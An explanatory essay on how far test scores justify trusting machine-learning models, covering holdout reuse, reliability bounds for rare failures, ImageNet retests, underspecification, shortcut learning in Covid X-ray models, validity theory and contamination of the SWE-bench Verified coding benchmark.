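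Real variants rarely make independent mistakes. The vendor trained them all on similar data, and some patients are hard for every alarm. In the extreme case, all 200 are wrong about the same patients, so they all get the same score and choosing the highest adds no bonus. If the correlation between any two alarms' mistakes is ρ, the expected bonus is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it falls by half, and the winner would score about 81.7%. Hardt and Recht describe a related property, model similarity, which means that the better of two models seldom gets a case wrong that the worse one gets right. They report that deep-learning models are more similar than their accuracies alone would imply. Similarity reduces only the bonus from selection. The 4.3-point margin for a single model is still needed, because the 1,000 patients may happen to be easy, which would make all 200 scores too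 high.

### When each variant responds to the last score

So far, the vendor could have written down all 200 variants before scoring any of them. In the development loop, the vendor can't do this because each variant depends on earlier scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists ordinary ways this happens: developers use the held-out data to adjust settings, choose a model's inputs, or decide when to stop training. The guarantee for a model fixed in advance then no longer applies.

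An example that Hardt and Recht use shows how bad this can get. Suppose someone builds 200 alarms, each with its answer for every possible patient fixed in advance by a coin toss. They score the alarms on the 1,000 test patients, discard those that score 50% or less, and let the remaining hundred or so vote. The vote is still a coin toss for a new patient, but it will be right for about 60% of the test patients, because each remaining alarm agrees with their outcomes slightly more often than chance and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The best of the 200 alarms alone would have scored about 54%. The 60% is also well outside the 6.7-point margin around the true accuracy of 50%. This does not contradict the union bound, because the voting alarm was not among the 200 and nobody could have built it without seeing their scores.

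When k variants are fixed in advance, the worst error among their scores grows like √(log k / n). When each variant may depend on earlier scores, it can grow like √(k/n). Hardt and Recht explain the difference with a tree of possible variants. An alarm can get from 0 to 1,000 of the 1,000 test patients right, so there are 1,001 possible scores. If the team always responds to a given score in the same way, there are 1,001 possible second variants, about a million possible third ones, and so on. The tree depends on the team's habits and not on the test patients, so the union bound applies to it. But the tree is so large that for 200 rounds on 1,000 patients the margin is about 83 percentage points, which is too wide to guarantee anything useful.

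Most developers are not trying to exploit the test set, and experiments on new data are needed to measure how much reuse has inflated scores in practice. But the calculation means that a vendor's record of how it developed the model matters. A vendor that tried 200 settings from a list and one that kept improving its model until it scored 85% can have tested the same number of variants and reached the same final score, but only the first vendor's record supports a 6.7-point margin.

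### Limiting what the test gives away

If the danger comes from what developers learn about the test cases, one remedy is to tell them less. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the held-out data. For each model they submit, it does the following:

1. It compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
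2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.01, say, plus some random noise), it returns the training score. The developers learn only that this score can be trusted.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and takes one unit from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group that hardly depend on any one member. Developers can't tailor a model to the quirks of particular patients if the answers they get would be almost the same without those patients. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, every one of m answers is within τ of the truth, as long as the budget lasts and the number of held-out cases is of the order of

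(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is roughly the amount of held-out data needed for m questions fixed in advance, and the second is how many times more is needed when each question can depend on earlier answers. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the amount of held-out data, as long as few of them reveal a gap between training and held-out scores.

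That proviso is hard for large neural networks to meet, because they often do much better on their training data than on new cases and would use up a unit of budget on almost every question. The constants in the proof are also very large. With 200 questions, a budget of 10, a 5-point margin and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 59 million held-out patients. Testing each of the 200 variants on its own fresh sample would take about 360,000. A tighter proof would lower the 59 million figure, and the algorithm may well perform better than its guarantee, but a hospital with 1,000 records can't cite the theorem to support its test results.

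Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set themselves an easier problem: keeping an honest leaderboard for a competition, where only the best result so far has to be right. Their algorithm compares each new submission with the best score already announced. If it is better by more than a fixed step η, the algorithm announces the new score, and otherwise it repeats the old one. Since an error rate can't fall below zero, it can improve by η at most about 1/η times, and all the other rounds reveal almost nothing. The tree of possible histories therefore has far fewer branches. With a suitable step, the announced best differs from the true best after k submissions by at most a constant times

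(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This guarantee is weaker than the one for models fixed in advance because it improves with the cube root of n rather than the square root. Without its constant, the expression gives 23 percentage points for 200 submissions scored on 1,000 patients and 2.7 points for 200 scored on a million. Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on real submission files from a contest run by the company Kaggle and found that it gave useful rankings and withstood practical attacks.

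The guarantee weakens when one participant enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives the data needed for a margin ε as roughly M/ε³ when one participant holds M accounts. Honest developers can have the same problem, since ten teams in one company that submit separately but share what they learn are much like one participant with ten accounts.

### When trial and error is sound

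Hardt and Recht accept any method of training, including trial and error, as long as the testing protocol stays reliable when developers repeatedly use it to improve their models. Textbooks advise keeping the test data in a "vault" until the very end, but researchers run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. A less strict approach is to hold back a second test set, as Netflix did in its contest to predict film ratings, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret and used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner.

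The hospital can likewise ask the vendor to score its chosen alarm once on 1,000 patients that no developer has used. The margin is then back to 4.3 points, however the vendor arrived at the alarm, and the expected score in the example above drops from 83.5% to the true 80%. This works only once, because if the alarm disappoints and the vendor revises it, the second set has started to guide development too.

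Learning theory offers another route, which relies on the training data alone. Instead of counting finished variants, theorists consider every model that a training method could have chosen, which they call the hypothesis class. They measure its richness by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest group of cases for which the class contains a model matching every possible set of labels. When d is finite and the number of training cases is of the order of

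(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

the method will, with probability at least 1 − δ, choose a model whose error is within ε of the best in the class. If d is infinite, there is no such guarantee. The number of adjustable settings is a poor guide to d. The curves sin(αx) have a single setting, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

Sterkenburg argues that such guarantees justify a learning method only relative to the assumptions built into the class. A vendor who considers only alarms that read blood pressure may find nearly the best of them and still have a bad alarm, because blood pressure is too weak a predictor of who will deteriorate. The vendor cannot use the theory to choose the class. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations where another would do well, so no algorithm is justified in every situation. Sterkenburg thinks this is no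 reason for scepticism. Like the pragmatist philosophers, he starts from what people already believe and have no real reason to doubt, and asks how they can best learn more from there.

He admits that deep learning fits this picture loosely. Developers try designs whose built-in assumptions they poorly understand, then defend the result by its test score. A held-out test avoids part of this difficulty because Hoeffding's inequality requires no assumption about which kinds of alarm work, though it still requires the tested patients to be a random sample of future patients.

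### Failures too rare to see in a test

A margin of a few points is useless when the acceptable failure rate is one in a million. For rare failures it is better to start from a test in which nothing went wrong. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n trials with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that

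p ≤ 3/n.

The rule of three says that if a model passes a thousand trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound is much tighter than the 4.3 points from Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers scores near 50%, where results vary more from sample to sample.

The n in the rule counts only trials in which the failure could have happened. If 50 of the hospital's 1,000 test patients deteriorated and the alarm caught them all, n for missed patients is 50, and the miss rate could still be almost 6%. The other 950 patients provide evidence only about false alarms.

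In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much reliability testing can establish for critical software. Suppose an engineer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). When s = t, this is one half, so a year without failure gives even odds of another. The most critical aircraft systems are required to have no more than roughly one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. For the engineer to give a program even odds of running that long without failing, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot establish reliability at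 this level.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, makes the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its value, rather than just putting a ceiling on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

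Testing for a more common failure takes far fewer miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so roughly four million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries. But a car that causes few injuries might still cause a disproportionate number of deaths, for instance if it handles ordinary traffic well and fails at high speed. Anyone who argues from injuries to deaths needs a reason to think that the two rise and fall together. Simulators can produce rare events deliberately, but testers then have to show that the simulated events are realistic.

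### Evidence from before the trial

Unlike Littlewood and Strigini's engineer, engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates, and update it with the test results. Suppose that what a carmaker knows about its cars before the road trial is evidence equivalent to 200 million miles without a death. The trial then has to supply only the remaining 75 million.

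The only remaining disagreement is about the 200 million. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work by some of the same researchers, which gave a Bayesian method for adding knowledge about a system's components to its operating record but did not discuss where that knowledge would come from. The paper also cites methods for engineers who have seen no failures, who can state their prior only vaguely, or who think the program may be perfect.

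The last of these is attractive for conventional software. An engineer with a proof that a brake controller meets its contracts can assign a sizeable probability to its never violating them, and each month of faultless operation supports that hypothesis. This prior is hard to defend for learned models because their failures are so easy to find. Dong and colleagues agree that prior knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning. When the requirement is extreme, a feasible test adds so little evidence that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. For example, ten thousand hours of faultless operation barely affect a claim about a billion hours, so anyone who believes the claim after such a test must have largely believed it before.

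### Weighting results by the operational profile

All these calculations treat the tested cases as a random sample of those in use. If the mix differs, anyone who knows the operational profile can weight the results to match it, but weighting reduces precision. Suppose the detector that errs in 2% of daylight scenes and 30% of dusk scenes was tested on 950 daylight scenes and only 50 dusk scenes. The margin for the dusk rate is then 19 points. For a driver who meets 30% of scenes at dusk, this contributes almost 6 points to the margin for the overall error rate, more than the whole margin for a test of 1,000 scenes in the right mix.

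Dong and colleagues take the idea much further. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability of a wrong answer on a random input as

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input from cell i turns up in use and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. They choose cells so small that all the inputs in one should have the same right answer. To find Opᵢ they fit a smooth distribution to collected data, and to find λᵢ they generate random inputs within the cell and count the mistakes. One labelled example can in this way stand for many slightly altered ones.

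A demonstration of the method uses an artificial problem in which a model sorts points on a square into classes. The square is divided into 62,500 cells. With equal weight for every cell, the average error is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the profile raises it to 0.49%, because the mistakes cluster near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points also fall.

The model's error on an ordinary test set, however, was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. If the test points are a random sample from the profile, the ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the same λ, so a gap this large needs explaining. The gap was even larger in a second example with sparse data (8.0% against 0.83%) and much smaller in a third with dense data (0.79% against 0.52%). The cell-wise errors, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the model is robust, may be low partly because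 the method treats the model's own majority answer as correct in cells with no labelled example. This can hide exactly the mistakes the method is supposed to find. The reported upper bound for the first example also looks too tight. It is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but the paper's own formula and variance would put it near 0.9%, unless the listed variances are really standard deviations.

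Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space and test only a sample of cells. They state their assumptions openly, including that the collected data represent actual use. That assumption often fails because developers deliberately balance their training data, collecting as many examples of rare classes as of common ones. They list learning an accurate profile from sparse data first among the unsolved difficulties. The weighted sum is correct by definition, and it is easy to use when there are only a few kinds of situation and somebody has counted how often each occurs, as with the dusk scenes. With thousands of cells, the result depends heavily on how someone filled in the cells that had no data.

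### What an update does to old evidence

Twelve years of driving would be evidence about only one model, and no carmaker would leave its software unchanged for that long. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model and may change its answer to any input. Strictly speaking, this produces a new model, and none of the bounds above apply to it until somebody tests it. Applying the old evidence to the new model requires one of several further assumptions.

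The simplest claim is that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Developers often have some reason to think so, since they retrained the model to correct known failures. But they have usually added those failures to the training data, so passing the same cases proves little, and a change that fixes one kind of case can make the model worse on another.

A weaker assumption can be checked. If the new version is wrong about a patient, either the old version was wrong too or the two gave different answers. Hence

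error of new version ≤ error of old version + share of cases on which they differ.

The hospital can measure the second term by running both alarms on the same records, without knowing what happened to the patients. If a long trial bounded the old alarm's error rate at 3% and the versions differ on 1% of patients, the new alarm's error rate is at most 4%, plus a margin for sampling error in the measured difference. This bound is less useful for very rare failures. Two driving models would have to agree in all but a tiny fraction of situations before the old model's mileage could usefully bound the new model's death rate. A car's actions also change the situations it faces next, so agreement on recorded scenes does not guarantee agreement on the road.

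One could also treat the versions as products of one development process and count the record of earlier versions as evidence about that process. This is close to Sterkenburg's remark that learning guarantees belong to the method and not to the particular model it selected. The approach requires that the vendor keep building and checking versions in the same way, and that the next version be no more unusual than those before it. The number of trials is then the number of versions, which is small. After ten updates that did no serious harm, the bound on the chance that the next one will do serious harm is still 26%.

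Repeated testing also reintroduces selection. Suppose every version of a model is slightly worse than required, and each is tested on fresh cases, with a 5% chance of passing by luck. A team that retrains and retests after every failure is more likely than not to get a pass within 14 attempts. If the team reports only that pass, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a pass on the first attempt.

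## Experiments that retest models on new data

Worst-case bounds for a reused test set are too wide to be useful, and they don't measure how much reuse has inflated real scores. Researchers can measure the inflation by collecting new cases, running existing models on them and comparing the results with the old scores. In the largest early experiment of this kind, scores fell a long way, though apparently not because of reuse.

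### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people have sorted into classes, such as "miniature schnauzer" and "street sign". Models have to choose among 1,000 of these classes, and for most of a decade developers compared their models on the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could:

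1. They collected candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, and kept to a similar period of uploads.
2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image.
3. They mixed original test images into the grids to learn how often workers picked those.
4. For each class they chose ten new images that workers had picked about as often as the original ones.
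5. They checked the result by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The best model's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, which means 63% more mistakes for someone relying on it.

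To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Let L be a model's error rate, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the populations of images that the two sets represent. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

L(S) − L(D) is the effect of fitting models to the old test images through repeated use. L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of any difference between the two populations, and L(D′) − L(S′) is chance variation in the new sample. Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it accounts for at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

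If reuse were the main cause, later models should have suffered most, because their developers had seen more results on the old images. Part of each new model's lead would then have disappeared on the new ones. But the models kept almost the same order, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old images therefore came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. This is strong evidence that the progress was real. Recht and colleagues admit that reusing the old images could still have inflated every model's score on them by about the same amount, without changing the models' order. Ruling this out would require images that the original team had set aside at random and kept hidden, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

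They suggest two reasons why reusing the same test images so often did little harm. Researchers may in effect follow a rule like Blum and Hardt's Ladder and notice only clear improvements. Or the models that developers build may be too similar to one another to fit the quirks of particular test images.

### How the choice of images moved the score

The remaining possible explanation was a difference between the two populations of images, and a further experiment showed how small that difference could be. The team assembled two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only how often workers had to have picked an image for it to be included. All three sets contained correctly labelled images.

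| How the team chose the new images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images changed the average score by about 14 points, as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the neural networks developed after AlexNet. Images that fewer workers pick are probably harder to recognise, so the new set may simply have been a little harder than the old one, despite the matching.

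Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could lower every score without changing the order. Give each image a difficulty τ and each image-recognition model a skill s, and suppose that the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

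A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every model. The results fit this quite well, since AlexNet's drop corresponds to a decrease of 0.31 in that number and the best model's to 0.36. The slope of 1.11 is therefore weak evidence that better models are more robust to new images, because a uniform increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points for a model at 83% than for one near 50%, where Φ is steepest.

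The team repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, and found that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones. A buyer who only wanted the better of two models could have trusted the old ImageNet ranking, but a buyer who needed 80% accuracy would have been misled by the old score, even though both test sets were built from the same website following the same instructions.

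### Equal scores, different models

A stable ranking is less helpful when the candidates' scores are practically equal, as they often are after trial and error. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that training and testing don't determine which of many equally scoring models results, even though these models behave differently in use.

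Their first example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. A computer fitting the curve will return one pair or the other depending on where its search started, and more early case counts won't help it choose between them.

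To test whether large neural networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting values. They confirmed that the resulting models scored similarly on the ordinary held-out test, then ran stress tests of particular kinds of behaviour that matter in use.

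For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, and 30 copies of a larger one, BiT, which had already been trained on a far bigger collection of images. For BiT, they also varied how they set the starting values. The stress tests included deliberately degraded ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

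| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Heavily altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. If their accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on degraded images, and high accuracy on one kind of damage did not reliably go with high accuracy on another. Even on the ordinary test, where the copies had nearly identical overall accuracies, any two gave different answers for 16% of the images. On ObjectNet, they gave different answers for about half.

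### The same effect in medical models

The medical experiments tested models designed for real use. One detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. The team trained ten copies on images from the United States and India, then tested them on a type of camera not used in training. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones (their AUC) varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and a gap this large had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance, according to a statistical test. Two copies whose predicted risks matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras differed noticeably on the new one. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from ten copies and 287 images.

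The evidence about skin disease is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory. They checked four skin types against chance, and only one stood out, with a 3% probability of a difference that large arising by chance. With four independent checks, the probability that at least one would look this unusual by chance is about 11%.

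The experiment with the model most like the hospital's alarm used records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every six hours, the model estimates a patient's risk of acute kidney injury in the next two days. The team trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well they identified patients at risk.

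Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning along with many other tests, but staff order extra measurements at other hours for patients they are worried about. The time of a test can therefore indicate what the staff already suspect, which is useful for prediction until the hospital changes its routine.

To see how much the versions depended on such habits, the team shifted each patient's records to another time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. The test is imperfect because kidneys work somewhat differently by day and by night. But in a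 preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test. The developers could therefore have removed that cue without lowering the ordinary score, but they would have had no reason to do so from that score alone.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then adapted each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models' ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed widely in how closely the degree to which they associated jobs with women or men matched the actual share of women in those jobs, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

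### Why a higher score does not settle it

Suppose every photograph of a bird in a collection shows it in the countryside and every photograph of a car shows it in a city. One model recognises shapes and another recognises backgrounds. Both will be right about every test image from that collection, so more such images wouldn't distinguish them, but a photograph of a pigeon in a city street would. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes from such cases that, without further assumptions, scores on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

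As a remedy, they look for the alternatives deliberately by training several models together and adding a penalty, cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂), for each pair. The gradient ∇f shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output, so the penalty is zero when the two models respond to entirely different changes. If several models still score well under this penalty, the data allow several ways of doing the task. Someone who knows the task then has to say which one is wanted, for example that "bird" refers to the animal's shape.

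This is compatible with the ImageNet result, where models that scored higher on the old images reliably scored higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues compared models whose scores ranged from about 21% to 83%, on new images very like the old. D'Amour and colleagues compared models within a few tenths of a point of each other, on images that were quite different. Their table shows both patterns, since BiT beat ResNet-50 on every stress test while copies of the same network differed unpredictably. A ten-point lead is therefore useful evidence about which model will do better in new conditions, but a lead of a tenth of a point is almost no evidence.

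This matters to the hospital because its vendor chose the best of 200 variants, many of which probably scored almost the same. The vendor's small final gain in score is weak evidence of how the chosen alarm will behave when blood pressure readings arrive twice a day instead of every hour. A stress test on records thinned to two readings a day would give better evidence. The result would apply only to that trained alarm, because retraining with a new seed could produce one that scores the same but fails the stress test.

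### X-ray models that read the label

Sometimes the wrong model scores higher on the ordinary test. In 2020 many researchers announced networks that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Like the original researchers, they took their positive and negative images from separate places, which is the weakness in Vandenburgh's example. The 408 positive images came from a public collection gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital.

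The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources. On X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. The team then tested other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excess complexity wasn't the cause. Performance also didn't improve when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it.

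The team used saliency maps to find the cues. These maps are a kind of post hoc explanation that highlights the pixels that most influence an output. They often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the edges of the image and the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

The maps were explanations of uncertain quality, but they led DeGrave and colleagues to a hypothesis that an experiment could confirm. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the network's output. The network's estimated odds of Covid rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the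 picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

On the ordinary test, a network that looked only at the lungs would have missed some patients whose X-rays appeared normal, while one that recognised the source could be right every time. Developers who kept the highest-scoring variant would therefore have been selecting for the mistake. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification, because retraining with another seed would probably not fix it; the developers would need different data.

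Collecting all the images in one region does not ensure that a network will work on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from overlapping hospital systems but different periods. Those networks did badly on the American collection and the images from papers. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can also act as cues. Cropping can remove a letter from an image, but it cannot remove these cues.

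Even a test at another hospital can miss the problem. Networks can learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and this ability carries over to new hospitals. If more men than women have Covid in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to examine which cues a network uses as well as how it scores. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found Covid-19 imaging models had no potential clinical use because of flaws and biases in their methods.

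### What has to be added to a score

These experiments show several ways for a correct score to lead to a wrong conclusion. Psychologists have long had a similar difficulty with intelligence tests, where the number of puzzles a person solves is easy to count and what it shows about the person is open to dispute. They developed validity theory to deal with it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which they revised in 2026, apply the theory to machine learning. Their central claim has the form

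M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for added assumptions and I is the conclusion. On this view a test is not valid or invalid in itself. What can be valid is a particular conclusion from its scores, and only as far as there is evidence for the assumptions. They recommend four steps: define the conclusion, state the conditions under which it follows, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

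The hospital could begin by stating its conclusion: "The alarm's score shows that we should install it on our wards." That breaks down into four smaller inferences, and the table lists the conditions for each, with some invented findings.

| Inference | What must be true | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, from the tested patients to others like them | The vendor fixed the alarm before scoring it, on a large enough random sample | The vendor scores the alarm once on 1,000 unused patients, and it is right about 80% of them |
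| Extrapolation, to other data | The alarm does about as well on this hospital's patients and records | It is right about 74% of 1,000 past patients here |
| Conceptualisation, from the test to the real task | A "correct" alert means useful warning that a patient is deteriorating | In a third of the correct alerts, a doctor had already ordered the transfer to intensive care |
| Decision, from performance to action | Calling a nurse at each alert does more good than harm, is fair to different groups of patients and has no bad side effects | Nobody has tested how nurses respond |

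The generalisation holds up well, with a margin of 4.3 points. The extrapolation fails for the vendor's 80%, but the hospital can replace that figure with its own 74%. The conceptualisation is only partly sound, because many of the alerts come too late to be useful. The decision has no evidence behind it. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such an argument to a bridge with several spans, where the failure of one can bring down the whole bridge, so the hospital should next focus on the nurses and the late alerts.

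In the last step, the hospital narrows its conclusion. It might say that the alarm is accurate enough for a trial in which nurses keep up their usual rounds, but it can't say that the alarm should go onto every ward. It would then repeat the four steps for that smaller claim. These inferences largely overlap with the steps from test to use, but the theory has no separate inference for the passage of time. The hospital would therefore have to add a condition that its patients, equipment and software stay much the same.

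Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether ImageNet scores measure progress in image classification generally. They find good support for the rankings of models but poor support for the absolute scores. Their evidence includes two recent alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet (2025) and ImageNot (2026), on which accuracy again fell a long way but the order of the models stayed the same. They also question the ImageNet competition's measure, which counted an answer as correct if any of a model's five guesses was the right label. A model that named the right breed of dog would get full marks even if its other four guesses were unrelated, such as "pirate" or "shovel".

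Rankings aren't always so stable. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how American children were faring at age 15. The best model for predicting school grades scored only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. When the organisers redrew the test sample at random, the winner changed more than half the time. The models were about equally poor, and their ranking mostly reflected luck.

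The theory doesn't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and the conditions are far easier to list than to check. Someone who knows the ward, for instance, still has to judge whether a stress test covers the right changes. The framework is mainly useful for identifying which assumption a buyer is making without evidence.

### Language models that have seen the test

Language models pose a further difficulty because developers train them on huge amounts of public text, which may include the test questions and answers. This problem, called contamination, violates the most basic condition of a held-out test, that the model was not trained on the test data. Developers can cause it accidentally by collecting a web page where someone discusses the test.

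SWE-bench Verified, which became a prominent example, contains 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, the model receives a report of a real bug and the project's code from before the repair. It must change the code so that the program passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it.

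OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the task description, such as fixes for two other bugs. Another 5.1% had assorted faults. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark.

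The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because they were hard. That share amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A programmer who could repair every bug but couldn't guess unstated requirements would therefore score at most about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left room for only about three more points of honest improvement.

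Some models seem to have learned the unstated requirements in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and the later software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score. Contamination could therefore be large enough to matter, but this doesn't prove that it caused the rise, since different models may have solved different tasks.

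To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns per task to draw out what each model had memorized. Other models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini gave details of the bug report and the exact lines that the fix had changed. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

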